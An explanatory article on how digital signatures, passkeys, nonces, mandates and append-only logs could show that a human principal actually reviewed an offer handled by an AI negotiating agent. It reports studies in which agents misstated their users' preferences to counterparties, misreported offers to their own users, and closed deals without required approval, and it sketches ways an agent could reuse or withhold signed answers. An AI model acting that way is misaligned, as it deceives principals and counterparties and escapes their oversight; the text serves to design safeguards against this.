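# Cryptographic proof that a human principal reviewed an offer handled by an AI agent

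## The claim that a principal has considered an offer, and the tools for checking it

An AI agent negotiating for someone may tell the other side that this person is considering an offer. The other side usually cannot check this. Engineers have proposed making the claim checkable with digital signatures on individual offers, credentials that set out what the agent may agree to, and logs in which nobody can delete an entry undetected. People disagree on how well these tools can show whether the person has read the offer.

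The agent is software. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, applies the word "agent" to identified and authorized software that uses a language model to interact with outside resources. The principal is the person or organisation that the agent negotiates for and that bears the result. The counterparty is the other side of the negotiation and wants to know whether the principal was consulted.

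In an invented example, a seller offers a buyer 10,000 valves at 10:00 for $41.50 each, $415,000 in all, and keeps the offer open until 17:00. At 10:05 the buyer's AI agent replies that its principal is considering the offer. The buyer has given the agent a secret limit of $43 a valve, so the seller doesn't know that the offer is already acceptable, at $15,000 below the buyer's limit for the whole order.

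The seller knows that waiting costs money. For up to seven hours it can't promise the valves to anyone else, and it bears the difference if the price of brass jumps in that time. It also matters who refuses the offer. If the agent turns down $41.50 by itself, the seller learns little, because the agent may have a standing instruction to refuse every first price. A refusal from a buyer who has seen the offer is much better evidence that the price is too high or the valves are unwanted, and the seller can then cut the price or go elsewhere.

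An agent can say that the buyer is considering an offer even if the buyer doesn't know about it. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports on 11,200 simulated negotiations under roughly these conditions, with eight language models and seven bargaining games. In some runs, one of the agents could consult a simulated user through a private channel; in the rest, both agents had only a written description of what their users wanted. Agents with a user to consult presented that user's flexible preference as a fixed limit in 17.35% of runs, compared with 2.92% without one. One simulated user called its figure "a strong target, not a hard minimum", but the agent told the counterparty that it was "non-negotiable".

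That experiment had no category for false claims of consultation, so it gives no rate for them. It does show agents misdescribing their principals' wishes to the other side, which is similar. The misdescription barely correlated with better deals (a median correlation of 0.08 within each model), so a seller can't assume that an agent will mislead only when doing so gets a better deal.

Still, many delays are honest. The buyer may be on a plane, or may need an engineer to check the pressure rating or a second signature for anything above $400,000. Sometimes the agent is also required to ask. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tests agents whose simulated principal sets one limit within which the agent may accept alone and a second, worse limit beyond which it may never accept. Between the two, the agent must ask. Suppose the valve buyer lets the agent accept alone at $40 or below, and an offer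 of $41.50 falls between the limits. An agent following its instructions would then write "my principal is considering it." The 17 models tested closed a deal or shared a protected document without a required approval in 2% to 23% of episodes, depending on the model. In 30% of the situations, the principal also tightened the limit partway through, so an agent working from old instructions could close a deal that its principal no longer wanted.

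Consultation can also increase earnings. In the experiment by Pan and colleagues, parties with a user to consult earned 13.7% more on average, and 35.8% more when bargaining only over the price of one good. The gain disappeared when the user answered every question with some version of "I'll leave it to you". The users were simulated, and real ones may add less or more. But the result suggests that a buyer has good reason to want the agent to stop and ask, at least if the buyer then gives a substantive answer.

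An honest agent can't easily explain any of this to the seller. Saying that $41.50 was more than it could accept alone but within the buyer's limit would reveal the buyer's position. Liu found that when a rule-based agent added one sentence stating its principal's limit, its average share of the available surplus fell from 0.70 to 0.00, because the scripted counterparty then offered exactly the limit and didn't move from it. Liu deliberately made that counterparty harsher than current language models, which often fail to exploit a limit they know. For the valves, the same sentence could raise the price from $41.50 to $43. Honest and dishonest agents therefore tend to give the seller the same bare statement.

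### Six things the claim can mean

The statement "My principal has considered it" combines at least six claims, and a tool that supports one of them may not support another.

1. **Authority:** the agent may negotiate for this buyer, and perhaps agree to a deal within limits.
2. **Delivery:** the offer reached the buyer's inbox, phone or approval page.
3. **Display:** a screen showed the offer to someone.
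4. **Response:** someone did something about it, such as pressing a button or sending a reply.
5. **Review:** the buyer read the offer and understood it well enough to judge it.
6. **Decision:** the buyer made up their mind to accept, refuse or make a counteroffer.

A later step does not always imply the earlier ones. An agent with full authority may never forward the offer. A buyer can decide without any review ("whatever they want, no"), and a standing rule in the buyer's software can respond to an offer that no screen ever displayed. A buyer can also review an offer without deciding. For "is considering it" to be strictly true at 10:05, the offer must have arrived, someone must have it open, and the matter must be undecided.

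Email read receipts raise part of the same problem. *Message Disposition Notification* (Hansen and Melnikov, 2017), the standard for such receipts, defines "displayed" to mean that the mail program showed the message to someone reading the mailbox, with "no guarantee that the content has been read or understood". "Processed" means that a rule or server handled the message without showing it to the user, and there may be no human user at all. A message marked "deleted" may or may not have been seen first. Receipts also record whether the user gave an explicit instruction or the software acted automatically. The standard has no value for "reviewed", and it's hard to see how a mail program could determine that a user had reviewed a message.

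The buyer and the seller must also have the same offer in mind. Pan and colleagues found that in about 13% of the runs with a user, agents misreported the negotiation to their own side, either by giving the user information that contradicted the record or by leaving out an important alternative. In one case, the agent told its user that the counterparty had offered $52 when the offer was $48. A buyer could therefore review an offer carefully and refuse it sincerely, and the seller would still learn nothing about the buyer's view of $41.50 if the agent had relayed a different price.

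### From an offer to a signature

A hash function deals with the problem of mismatched offers. It turns any piece of data into a short string of fixed length, and everyone who runs the function on the same bytes gets the same string. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits, which people usually write as 64 characters. Suppose the seller records the offer like this:

`item=valve; quantity=10000; unit_price_usd=41.50; opens=10:00; closes=17:00`

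Changing 41.50 to 41.60 in the record produces an unrelated hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second record with the same hash. If the buyer's reply contains the hash, the seller can compare it with the hash of its own copy to check whether the reply concerns this exact offer.

The hash function operates on bytes, though, not their meaning. If two programs write the price and quantity of the same offer in different orders, they get different hashes. *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026), a draft specification from the company EMILIA Protocol, addresses this by prescribing one canonical way to write the record before it is hashed.

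Anyone can compute a hash, so a hash alone gives no clue about who replied. For that the buyer needs a key pair: two mathematically linked numbers, one of which (the private key) stays secret while the other (the public key) can go to anybody. A digital signature is the result of a calculation with the private key that others can check with the public key. If *m* is the message that the buyer wants to sign, the steps are:

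- *h* = SHA-256(*m*)
- *s* = Sign(private key, *h*)
- Verify(public key, *h*, *s*) = true or false

The seller recomputes *h* from the message it received and runs the last step. A result of "true" means that someone or something able to use the private key signed exactly that message. If a single character has changed since the signing, the result is "false".

By itself, a signature shows only that a key was used on certain bytes. If the agent holds the private key, it can sign "my principal is considering it" whether or not that is true. The signed content also matters, because a seller can't tell from a signature on the offer record alone whether the signer meant "received", "no" or "give me an hour". The proposals for signing each offer therefore centre on a confirmation, a message signed with the principal's key that refers to one exact offer and records a response to it.

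A public key doesn't identify its owner. Someone has to vouch that it belongs to the buyer, usually by keeping a directory of keys. Schrock acknowledges how much depends on this. In the draft's sample data, the approver has the identifier "jchen-controller", and a valid receipt shows that the key enrolled under that identifier signed the action. The directory's operator asserts that the identifier stands for a person named Jordan Chen, but the signature can't prove it. Schrock also says that verifying a receipt does not establish that the approver understood what they signed.

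### Nonces, passkeys, credentials and logs

If the seller makes the same offer again tomorrow, with the same quantity, price and hours, the agent could resend today's signed reply and the signature would still verify. This is possible because the record above contains no date, so its bytes would be identical. A nonce, a fresh random number that the signed message has to include, prevents this. Schrock's draft requires at least 128 random bits, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so nobody can guess the number and sign ahead of time. If the seller issues a nonce at 10:06 and a signed reply containing it arrives at 10:20, someone made that signature within those fourteen minutes. The seller gets this assurance only if it chose the number itself or trusts whoever did, because an agent that picks its own nonce could have picked it the day before.

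The private key must also be kept away from the agent, and passkeys are the most familiar tool for that. A passkey is a key pair that people use instead of a password to log in to a website. The private key is stored in an authenticator, which may be a phone, a laptop or a small security key. *Web Authentication* (2026), the passkey specification from the web standards body W3C, provides that nobody should ever see the private key, including the device's owner. To request a signature, the website sends a random challenge, which serves as a nonce. The authenticator then signs some data of its own together with a hash of data that includes the challenge and the website's address.

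Two of the flags in the authenticator's own data matter here:

- **User presence** means that someone interacted with the device, typically by touching it. The result is a plain yes or no.
- **User verification** means that the device also checked a PIN, a password or a biometric such as a fingerprint.

Because the signature covers both flags, the agent can't switch one on afterwards without invalidating the signature.

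In the valve example, this would let the seller distinguish a reply that software produced alone from one that involved a touch and a fingerprint, if the seller trusts the device. The seller would not learn whose fingerprint it was. W3C notes that user verification does not concretely identify a person to the website, and several people may have enrolled their fingers on the same device. A passkey also works only with the website that registered it, so the buyer's own approval page would probably request the touch, and the seller would have to get the result and the public key for checking it from that page.

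The W3C specification defines user consent to include reading and understanding the prompts, and describes a signature made at login or purchase as the authenticator's assertion that the user has consented. But the device can detect only a touch, a PIN or a fingerprint. Of the six claims, the flags are good evidence for the claim that the buyer responded. Anything they suggest about review depends on what the buyer saw and how closely the buyer looked at it.

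Checking an agent's authority requires a different tool, a credential, which is a signed statement about someone or something that its holder can show to others. (W3C also uses the word for the key pair itself.) *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a credential that a user issues to an agent. It contains the agent's identity and properties, its permissions and their limits, and information about the user. A third party could then verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific human, and that it has permission for the action at hand. This is needed because, as South observes, agents at present often act indistinguishably from their users.

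With such a credential, the seller could check at 10:05 that the agent represents the buyer and may purchase valves. This establishes the agent's authority but none of the other five claims, since the buyer could have issued the credential a month before the seller offered $41.50. A mandate is a credential that states in advance what the agent may agree to, within which limits and until when. *Agent Delegation Receipts* (2026), a draft at the IETF, which standardises internet protocols, has the user sign a mandate before the agent takes any action.

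The last tool is an append-only log, a record in which outsiders can detect later deletion or alteration. If the buyer's firm instead keeps its signed confirmations in an ordinary database, an administrator can delete one or insert another after a dispute begins. Many append-only logs use a Merkle tree. The operator hashes every entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash, the root, remains. The operator signs and publishes the root. Altering any entry changes the root. To prove that the buyer's confirmation is among a million entries, the operator needs to supply only about twenty hashes (2²⁰ is slightly more than a million), and the seller can recompute the root from those and the confirmation.

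Public logs of this kind already exist for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, 2021) explains that the logs don't stop anyone from issuing a bad certificate, but they let interested parties, particularly those it names, find out about it. IETF's draft *SCITT Architecture* (2023) applies a similar design more widely, to signed statements about supply chains. Schrock describes the later standard as deliberately agnostic about what a statement means and what authority lies behind it. The same would hold in the valve example. If the agent signs "my principal is considering it" with its own key and submits the message at 10:05, the log will preserve it whether or not the buyer has ever seen the offer.

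## The case for a signed confirmation of each offer

Some engineers want the principal to answer each important offer with a signing key that the agent can't use, to prevent false claims that the principal was consulted. They say that the agent can't produce the signature by itself, that each signature is valid for only one offer, and that outsiders can check it without trusting the company that runs the agent.

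HARP, the Human Authorization & Review Protocol, is a draft specification designed mainly for coding agents. It objects that people now click "approve" inside the program that the agent controls. Nothing ties the click to a particular command, so a person may approve "run tests" and the system may then run something else. HARP puts the signing key on the person's phone instead. HARP's *Security* claims that even a fully compromised code editor then can't sign an approval.

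Schrock is more concerned with outsiders. A click is usually recorded in a database that the operator of the approval system can edit, but an auditor or counterparty may need evidence they can still rely on if they are in a dispute with that operator or its service shuts down. Logging in doesn't solve this. If the valve buyer logs in at 9:00, everything the agent does that day happens inside a valid session, and so does everything a fraudster does after taking control of the agent. A signature on the offer of $41.50 covers only that offer.

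### A draft from one company

Schrock's Authorization Receipts draft gives the fullest procedure. Version 11 appeared on 9 August 2026 and version 12 a week later. Neither is a standard. Anyone may submit such a draft to the IETF, and it lapses after six months unless the author renews it. The IETF lists version 11 as an individual's document with no publication stream and "unknown" consensus.

Outsiders have tested little of it so far, as Schrock acknowledges. Three verifiers in different programming languages give the same results, but all three come from Schrock's repository. A separately written verifier passed 164 test cases on 11 July 2026, before version 11 defined the package that a counterparty would check in advance. That package has one verifier and 27 test cases, also from Schrock's repository.

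The draft's main example is a $2.4 million wire transfer that an agent proposes to release. Applying the procedure to the valve offer requires adapting it so that the "action" is the buyer's response.

### From the offer to the signature

Software on the buyer's side first writes the offer in canonical form, so that everyone gets the same hash. The draft uses JSON, a common text format for data, with the fields in alphabetical order and no spaces between them:

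`{"closes":"17:00","item":"valve","opens":"10:00","quantity":10000,"unit_price_usd":"41.50"}`

A full record would also name the agent, the type of action, the system it affects, the approval policy and the time of the request. The price is in quotation marks because the draft forbids numbers with decimals, which one program might write as 41.5 and another as 41.50. Programs must also reject a record that has two fields with the same name. Otherwise a record could contain two prices, and the buyer's screen might show one while the seller's software used the other.

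The software then puts the offer's hash into another record, which Schrock calls the authorization context. The principal signs this context. If the buyer's firm requires two approvers for any purchase above $400,000, its main fields might look like this:

| Field | Content in the valve deal | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Action hash | Hash of the $41.50 offer | Ties the signature to this offer |
| Policy and its hash | The two-approver rule, in its current version | Stops a signature under an old rule from counting |
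| Initiator and approver | The buyer's agent; the head of purchasing | Keeps the agent from approving its own proposal |
| Audience | The seller's web address | Stops anyone from using the signature with another seller |
| Authorization instance | A random number from the seller | Identifies this attempt at approval |
| Nonce | A different random number for each approver | Makes each approver's context unique |
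| Issue and expiry times | 10:01 and 17:00 | Makes the signature lapse with the offer |

An optional field can hold a hash of the text on the approver's screen, as a partial defence against misleading displays.

The authorization instance is the important number for the seller. Schrock requires it to come from the party that will rely on the signature, or from a component that party trusts, and forbids the software that presents the signatures from choosing it. The seller would send it with the offer. *OAuth Transaction Authorization Challenge* (Rosomakho, 2026) describes a similar idea, in which a service that receives a request through an agent can send back a challenge for that one operation and wait for someone to approve it.

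The same number also prevents the agent from combining approvals given on different occasions. Suppose only the head of purchasing approved the valves on Monday, and only the finance director approved them on Tuesday. The agent might try to submit the two signatures together. Even if the offer and policy were identical on both days, the signatures would contain different authorization instances, so the seller's software would reject the pair.

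To sign, the approver uses a passkey. The complete calculation is a chain of hashes:

- *a* = SHA-256(offer record)
- *c* = SHA-256(context, which contains *a*)
- *d* = SHA-256(browser data, which contains *c*)
- *s* = Sign(private key, authenticator data followed by *d*)

In passkey terms, *c* is the challenge. The draft also requires the user verification flag, so a touch without a PIN or biometric isn't enough. Any later change to the offer alters all three hashes, so the signature no longer verifies.

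The signature only helps if the approver holds the key. Schrock recommends a key that never leaves the approver's phone or security key, but also accepts a software key on the approver's own computer, which gives less assurance. In some older systems, the operator signs on the approver's behalf after the approver logs in. Schrock wants these receipts labeled and tells verifiers to treat them as the operator's word. The valve seller would then be trusting the agent's operator again, which the signature was supposed to make unnecessary.

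### Refusals and single use

Approvers also sign their refusals. The signature covers the context hash in an envelope that marks the decision as "denied", so a refusal is as attributable as an approval. This is probably half the scheme's value to the valve seller, who can then tell a refusal by the head of purchasing from one the agent issued under its standing instruction to turn down every first price.

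The draft covers refusals in less detail than approvals, though. The passkey signs *c* itself for an approval, but for a refusal the challenge would presumably have to be a hash of both *c* and the word "denied", since otherwise the same signature could serve for either answer. Schrock also has the software assemble and log the full receipt only when an approved action goes ahead. Negotiators would want to log refusals too, since a negotiation can contain many refusals and at most one final acceptance.

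Each approval attempt ends only once, when the action commits, someone denies it or it expires. If the agent presents the same acceptance twice, the seller's order system finds that the authorization instance has already been used and refuses to book another 10,000 valves. This works only if all the order systems share one record of used instances. If the seller's American and European offices keep separate records, each might accept the same signature once. Schrock therefore claims single use only among systems that share a record.

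### The checks in order

Before relying on the package, the seller's software has to:

1. reject it if any part is missing, unknown or duplicated;
2. recompute the offer's hash;
3. recompute the hash of each approver's context, and check that all the contexts agree on the offer, policy, audience and authorization instance;
4. check that the authorization instance is the one the seller issued;
5. check each signature against a public key that the seller independently trusts, and check the user verification flag;
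6. check that the right people signed, that enough of them did, that nobody signed twice, and that the agent isn't among them;
7. check by its own clock that no context has expired;
8. check that the audience is this seller;
9. get any current information that its policy requires, such as whether the buyer's firm has revoked a key;
10. verify any separate authorization that the contexts refer to;
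11. evaluate the current policy again and compare its hash with the signed one.

The result is "satisfied", "refuse" or "indeterminate". For instance, if the seller's policy requires checking the buyer's list of revoked keys and the list is offline, the seller gets "indeterminate" and may not treat that as a pass. Even "satisfied" is only evidence, so the seller, or whoever controls the action, still has to decide what to do.

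Checks 6 and 11 suit a bank better than a seller. A bank releasing a wire can know who must approve it, but the valve seller usually doesn't know who at the buyer's firm must approve a $415,000 purchase. The draft doesn't allow the seller to simply accept a list from the agent. The two firms could name the approvers in a framework contract and update the list when staff change. With a first-time buyer, the seller would need another source for the list or have to accept weaker evidence.

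An arbitrator reviewing the deal a year later runs a shorter series of checks offline. These cover the hashes, the signatures, the number and separation of the approvers, the proof of entry in a log, and whether the recorded times fall inside the window. They establish that the receipt was valid at the time of the deal, so it would still pass even if the head of purchasing's key had been revoked an hour later.

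### Whose key it is

For check 5 the seller needs the approver directory, each organisation's signed list of its approvers' keys. An entry contains an identifier, a public key, how the approver holds the private key, the approver's roles, and the dates the key is valid. When the head of purchasing gets a new phone, the firm adds an entry and closes the old one. The software arranges the entries in a hash tree, as in a log, so a receipt can include proof that the key is in the directory, and the seller doesn't need live access to it.

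Schrock insists that the organisation sign the directory with its own key, rather than leave this to the operator of the approval service. Without the head of purchasing's private key, the operator can't forge their signature, but if it controls the directory, it can enrol its own key under their name and sign with that. If an organisation lets the operator run the directory, an administrator or several existing approvers must countersign each new entry. Verifiers must treat a directory that only the operator has signed as no more than the operator's own claim. The draft's reference software doesn't yet apply this downgrade.

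These rules protect the buyer's firm against its software supplier. The valve seller also has to consider that the buyer's firm might mislead it. The firm signs its own directory, so it could enrol a key for the "head of purchasing" and leave the phone with an assistant, or put a software key on a server that signs everything automatically. The seller can make the use of a server much less likely by accepting only keys with evidence, recorded at enrolment, that they are bound to hardware, but this doesn't prevent the firm from leaving the phone with an assistant.

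### Four responses instead of two

A negotiator needs more options than approve and deny. HARP lets a developer put custom buttons on the approver's screen, but each button must map to one of those two, so a "Give me an hour" button would count as an approval or a rejection. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) proposes a protocol for teams of people and agents that also lets a reviewer replace the agent's draft with an edited version, abstain or escalate.

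None of these protocols defines responses to a commercial offer. A plausible adaptation would use four:

| Response | Extra content the principal signs | Does it close the request? |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | None | Yes |
| Declined | None | Yes |
| Countered | Hash of the counteroffer | Yes, and the counteroffer starts a new one |
| Seen but undecided | None | No |

The signed context would have to include the name of the response. Otherwise, an agent could collect a signature for "seen but undecided" and present it as an acceptance. The approval page would therefore ask for the response first, include it in the context, and only then request the touch and the fingerprint.

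A signed counteroffer protects both sides against a careless agent. If the buyer answers a $41.50 offer with $40, the signature ties the $40 record to that offer. The agent then can't give the seller a validly signed counteroffer of $39.

"Seen but undecided" is the answer closest to what the agent claimed at 10:05, and the one that the existing protocols handle worst. With Schrock's draft or HARP, a request waits until someone approves or rejects it or it expires, so a buyer who has read the offer and wants to think looks the same as one who never opened it. CHAP's "abstain" comes nearer, since Shahid and colleagues want it to be distinguishable from silence or a timeout. But a person who abstains declines to decide, while the valve buyer intends to decide later.

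A "seen but undecided" response can't follow the single-use rule in the same way, because it must leave the offer open. The buyer might sign it at 10:07 and then sign "accepted" at 15:00. If the seller asks again at 14:00, it should send a new number with the question so that the agent can't reuse the 10:07 answer.

The seller's order system can also block the valve booking until it has a valid signed acceptance. This is the strongest of the three kinds of deployment that Schrock describes, in which the system that performs the action checks the evidence first. No such action depends on a signed "seen but undecided", which only gives the seller some evidence to weigh when deciding whether to keep waiting.

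### When the principal signed

To date a signature, the seller needs one event that must have come before it and one that must have come after. The seller's own fresh number provides the earlier limit. A log entry provides the later one, because the log can't contain the hash of a signature that hasn't been made yet. An independent timestamp service can also provide the later limit by signing the hash together with the current time.

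Suppose the seller sends the offer and a fresh number at 10:00, and the log records the confirmation at 10:07. Then:

10:00 ≤ time of signature ≤ 10:07

The clocks that produced those two times may disagree slightly, so HARP recommends allowing for a 60-second difference. The later limit is also only as reliable as the log's clock, so a log on the buyer's own server adds little assurance.

The seller could get the same interval without a log by noting when the confirmation arrived. The log is more useful to an arbitrator who doesn't trust either party's notes. But the arbitrator has weaker grounds for the earlier limit than the seller, because the seller might have picked the number the day before and given it to the buyer. Schrock's context includes a field that may help, the hash of the log's most recent receipt. Nobody could have known that hash before the receipt existed, so the new context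 must have been created after it. This establishes the order of events but not their exact times.

The interval does not measure reading time. The buyer may have glanced at the offer and signed at 10:00:30, and the confirmation may then have waited in a queue for six and a half minutes. Or the buyer may have studied the offer until 10:06:50. The seller would see 10:00 and 10:07 in both cases.

Still, the buyer can have spent at most seven minutes on this offer before signing. A limit like that is sometimes informative. If a sixty-page contract arrived at 10:00 and the log recorded its acceptance forty seconds later, nobody read it in that time, though the buyer may have seen an earlier draft. But forty seconds is enough time to read a one-line offer of valves.

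The device's own clock is weak evidence of when the approver signed, because the phone's owner can usually change it. In Schrock's sample data, the signing-time field is also outside the context that the approver signs, so whoever assembles the package can edit it without invalidating the signature.

Version 12 of the draft adds a warning about backdating. Suppose a thief gets the buyer's phone and PIN on Friday and signs an acceptance dated Wednesday. No one can distinguish it from a genuine acceptance made on Wednesday using only the signature and the date. Schrock says a verifier that needs to establish the order of events must have independent evidence of it, such as a log root the verifier accepted before the theft or an outside timestamp. Without such evidence, the answer has to be "indeterminate".

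### How the log proves an entry, and its own history

Suppose the log has four entries at 10:07 and the buyer's confirmation is the third. Let H₁ to H₄ be the hashes of the entries. The operator computes:

- H₁₂ = SHA-256(H₁ followed by H₂)
- H₃₄ = SHA-256(H₃ followed by H₄)
- R₄ = SHA-256(H₁₂ followed by H₃₄)

To prove that the confirmation is in the log, the operator gives the seller an inclusion proof, which consists of H₄ and H₁₂. The seller computes H₃ from the confirmation, combines it with H₄ to get H₃₄, combines that with H₁₂, and compares the result with the root, R₄. Schrock's receipt contains both the proof and the signed root, so the seller can check the proof without contacting the log.

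An inclusion proof doesn't rule out later tampering, so the operator also provides a consistency proof. Suppose the log has eight entries by 11:00 and its new root is R₈ = SHA-256(R₄ followed by H₅₆₇₈), where H₅₆₇₈ is the combined hash of the four new entries. The operator gives H₅₆₇₈ to anyone who kept the old root, R₄, so they can compute R₈ themselves. If the operator had deleted the buyer's confirmation after 10:07, the first half of the tree would no longer produce R₄, and the operator couldn't find a hash that connected the old root to the new one.

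A dishonest operator can also keep two trees, showing the seller one that contains the buyer's refusal and the buyer's auditor one that omits it. Each tree has a valid signature on its root, and every inclusion and consistency proof works within its own tree, so neither the seller nor the auditor can detect this alone.

The seller and the auditor can detect an operator that keeps two histories by comparing roots or by relying on witnesses. A witness is an independent party that receives each new root, checks the operator's signature and the consistency proof from the last root it accepted, and then signs the new root. If the seller and the auditor both require the same honest witness's signature, the operator can't maintain two histories, because the witness won't sign a root that conflicts with one it has already signed.

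Schrock requires witnesses to be under separate administrative control, with their own keys, so several processes on the operator's servers don't count. Shahid and colleagues give similar advice for CHAP, where a central service called the Coordinator checks messages and keeps the log. To protect against a dishonest Coordinator, they recommend an outside log with witnesses under different control.

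That outside log would follow the SCITT design, and Schrock's receipts can go into a SCITT log too. In SCITT, a "receipt" is only the log's proof of entry, while Schrock's receipt also contains the offer and the approvers' signatures.

Witnesses don't help when an event is never entered in the log. Suppose the buyer signs a refusal at 10:10 and the agent withholds it to keep the seller waiting. The log has no trace of the refusal, and all its proofs are still valid. The buyer's phone may have a copy, and Shahid and colleagues point out that in CHAP, the sender of a suppressed message can expose the suppression because it keeps its own record. But the seller doesn't have the buyer's copy, and can't tell from the missing entry whether the buyer never answered or the agent withheld the answer.

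An auditor can learn something from a missing entry only if the entry was required. If an order system must not book a purchase without a signed acceptance, and the auditor finds a booked purchase without one, someone bypassed the control. No comparable rule would make an agent log that its principal hasn't looked at an offer.

### What the draft says a receipt leaves open

Schrock lists several things that verifying a receipt offline does not establish:

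- **Current status of the key:** the firm may have revoked it since.
- **Single use everywhere:** an order system with its own separate record may have accepted the same approval.
- **Comprehension:** the approver may not have understood the offer.
- **Legality:** the signature ties a key to an action, and doesn't settle whether a contract is binding.
- **Safety:** an approver can approve a harmful action.
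- **Execution:** the approved purchase may never have taken place.

Schrock adds that two approvers may collude, someone may coerce an approver, or one person may control two enrolled identities. The receipt would name the approvers in each case, which may deter some fraud but can't prevent it. The draft also restricts signed approvals to rare, high-risk actions, because people who must sign all day stop reading. A signed approval would therefore suit the $415,000 purchase better than each step of a long price negotiation.

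The draft comes with machine-checked proofs that, within a mathematical model, no approval works twice and no agent approves its own action. But the model assumes that signatures are perfect, and it doesn't cover the internals of passkeys, the accuracy of clocks, the completeness of the log or how an AI model will behave.

### HARP and CHAP

In HARP, the person signs a decision, which contains the hash of the proposed action, the answer (approve or refuse), an expiry time, a nonce and the scope of the approval. The same signed format therefore covers both approvals and refusals, which is tidier than Schrock's separate envelope. The signing key must stay on the approver's mobile device. A local program called the enforcer intercepts the agent's action and performs it only if the decision is valid.

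However, that program runs on the principal's side. HARP protects a person against their own agent, and its stated goals don't include convincing a stranger. The valve seller could check the signature if it had the buyer's public key. But the decision's nonce comes from the buyer's side, so the seller could only rule out an old answer by getting its own fresh number into the proposed action.

In CHAP, people and agents sign messages with their own keys, so the head of purchasing signs an approval and the agent signs its draft. Each message also contains the hash of the previous log entry. The Coordinator can't forge a participant's message because it doesn't have the participant's key. But Shahid and colleagues make signatures optional, and a basic CHAP system has only an ordered log, which a seller would have to trust. A person's signing key may be an ordinary local key that the software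 links to a company login. That is convenient for a team that signs many messages a day, but a passkey on a separate phone would give the valve seller more assurance that the agent couldn't reach the key.

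## The case for a signed mandate given in advance

The seller mainly wants to sell its valves. If the buyer's agent can accept $41.50 at 10:05 and the buyer then has to pay, the seller gets its $415,000 whether or not the buyer ever opened the offer. So the seller arguably needs proof that the agent has authority, and proof that the buyer paid attention adds little. Even if the head of purchasing studied every line of the offer, the seller has no deal if the firm doesn't let them spend more than $100,000.

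Companies already trade on this basis. A supplier that receives an order from a purchasing clerk may ask whether the clerk is authorized to place orders that large, but it rarely asks whether the chief executive has read the order.

A mandate can also remove the wait. If it covers $41.50, the agent can accept within seconds, and the seller doesn't have to hold the valves until 17:00. A signed confirmation gives the seller evidence about the delay only after the seller has already lost something by waiting.

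Constant confirmations are also bad for the principal. In *AESP*, a protocol for agents that spend money, Wang (2026) argues that a human who must approve every call to an outside service gains nothing by delegating. South describes a marketing analyst who tells an agent to move an advertising budget to wherever it gets the most clicks. The agent may make hundreds of changes in a few seconds, too many for the analyst to approve one by one. It seems better for the analyst to set a budget and a list of permitted campaigns once, with time to think.

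### When an agent's acceptance binds its principal

This argument only works if the buyer really is bound, which is a question for agency law. The standard American reference is the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, published by the American Law Institute in 2006. It isn't a statute, but US courts often rely on it. It distinguishes two kinds of authority:

- **Actual authority** (section 2.01) exists when the agent reasonably believes, from what the principal has communicated to it, that the principal wants it to act as it does.
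- **Apparent authority** (section 2.03) exists when a third party reasonably believes that the agent has authority, and that belief can be traced to something the principal said or did.

Suppose the buyer signs a mandate for valves at up to $43 and the agent shows it to the seller. Later, the buyer privately tells the agent not to go above $41 but leaves the mandate in force. If the agent accepts $41.50 anyway, it acts without actual authority. The seller could still argue apparent authority, because it relied on a document the buyer signed.

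An agent that merely announces "I'm authorized to buy" gives the seller a much weaker position, since the seller's belief then comes from the agent. A mandate signed with the buyer's key is a statement by the buyer. This is probably the best legal reason for a seller to ask for one. (A principal can also become bound by approving an unauthorized deal afterwards, which lawyers call ratification.)

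It isn't settled how far these rules apply to software. The test for actual authority depends on what the agent reasonably believes, which is awkward to apply to a program. South and colleagues think verifiable delegation would reduce the need to rely on apparent authority. They also point to a case in which Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for wrong information from its chatbot. The airline lost because the chatbot was part of its website. The ruling suggests that a company can't easily avoid responsibility for its agent, though giving a customer wrong information is quite different from agreeing to buy 10,000 valves.

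The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 US states have adopted, gives the seller another reason to check the mandate. South and colleagues explain that the parties to an electronic deal can agree on a security procedure. If one party skips it and misses an error it would have caught, the other may be able to avoid the consequences of that error. Suppose the two firms agree that the seller will check a mandate for every order above $400,000. If an order meant for 10,000 valves arrives as an order for 100,000 and the seller ships without checking, the buyer may not have to pay for the extra 90,000.

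### Acting as the user or for the user

South calls it impersonation when an agent works with its user's own login. If the buyer's agent orders valves that way, the seller's records show the head of purchasing placing the order, whether or not a human responded.

South wants agents to act "on behalf of" the user instead. The agent would present an access token, a small signed file that a service checks before it allows a request. The token would name both the user who delegated and the agent that is acting. The seller's records would then accurately show that the agent placed the order on behalf of the head of purchasing, rather than give the impression that a person was involved.

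South and colleagues explain how a user could set this up with existing login systems. It takes three tokens:

1. The buyer logs in to an identity provider, a service that vouches for its users, and gets an ID token.
2. The buyer registers the agent with the provider. An agent-ID token identifies the software and may describe its capabilities and limits.
3. The buyer signs a delegation token. It refers to the other two tokens, for instance by their hashes, and states what the agent may do, when the permission expires and where to check for revocation.

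The seller can verify all three with the provider. In a negotiation between two agents, both sides would do this, since the buyer also wants to know that the other agent speaks for the seller.

The limits have to be precise enough for ordinary software to enforce. "Buy valves at a sensible price" is too vague, because two language models may disagree on what is sensible. South and colleagues therefore want structured rules, such as `unit_price_usd <= 43`. A language model may draft the rules from the user's instructions, and the user then corrects and approves them. South and colleagues admit that the user may miss a mistake in the translation. For example, a user who meant $43 including delivery might sign a rule that leaves delivery out. The signature would be valid, but the mandate would let the agent pay more than the user intended.

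Structured rules also work better for prices and quantities than for instructions like "don't annoy a supplier we'll need next year." Much of what a negotiator weighs is hard to write as a rule, so a buyer may have to choose between a narrow mandate that covers few offers and a broad one that permits deals they would dislike.

### AP2 and its two modes

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* applies mandates to shopping, with a checkout mandate covering what the agent buys and a payment mandate covering how it pays. South (2025) attributes the protocol to Google and describes an earlier version in which the user signed an "Intent Mandate" and then a "Cart Mandate". The rules around such protocols are still changing. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) reports that the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops passkey standards, has formed working groups on authenticating agents and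 on delegation for commerce.

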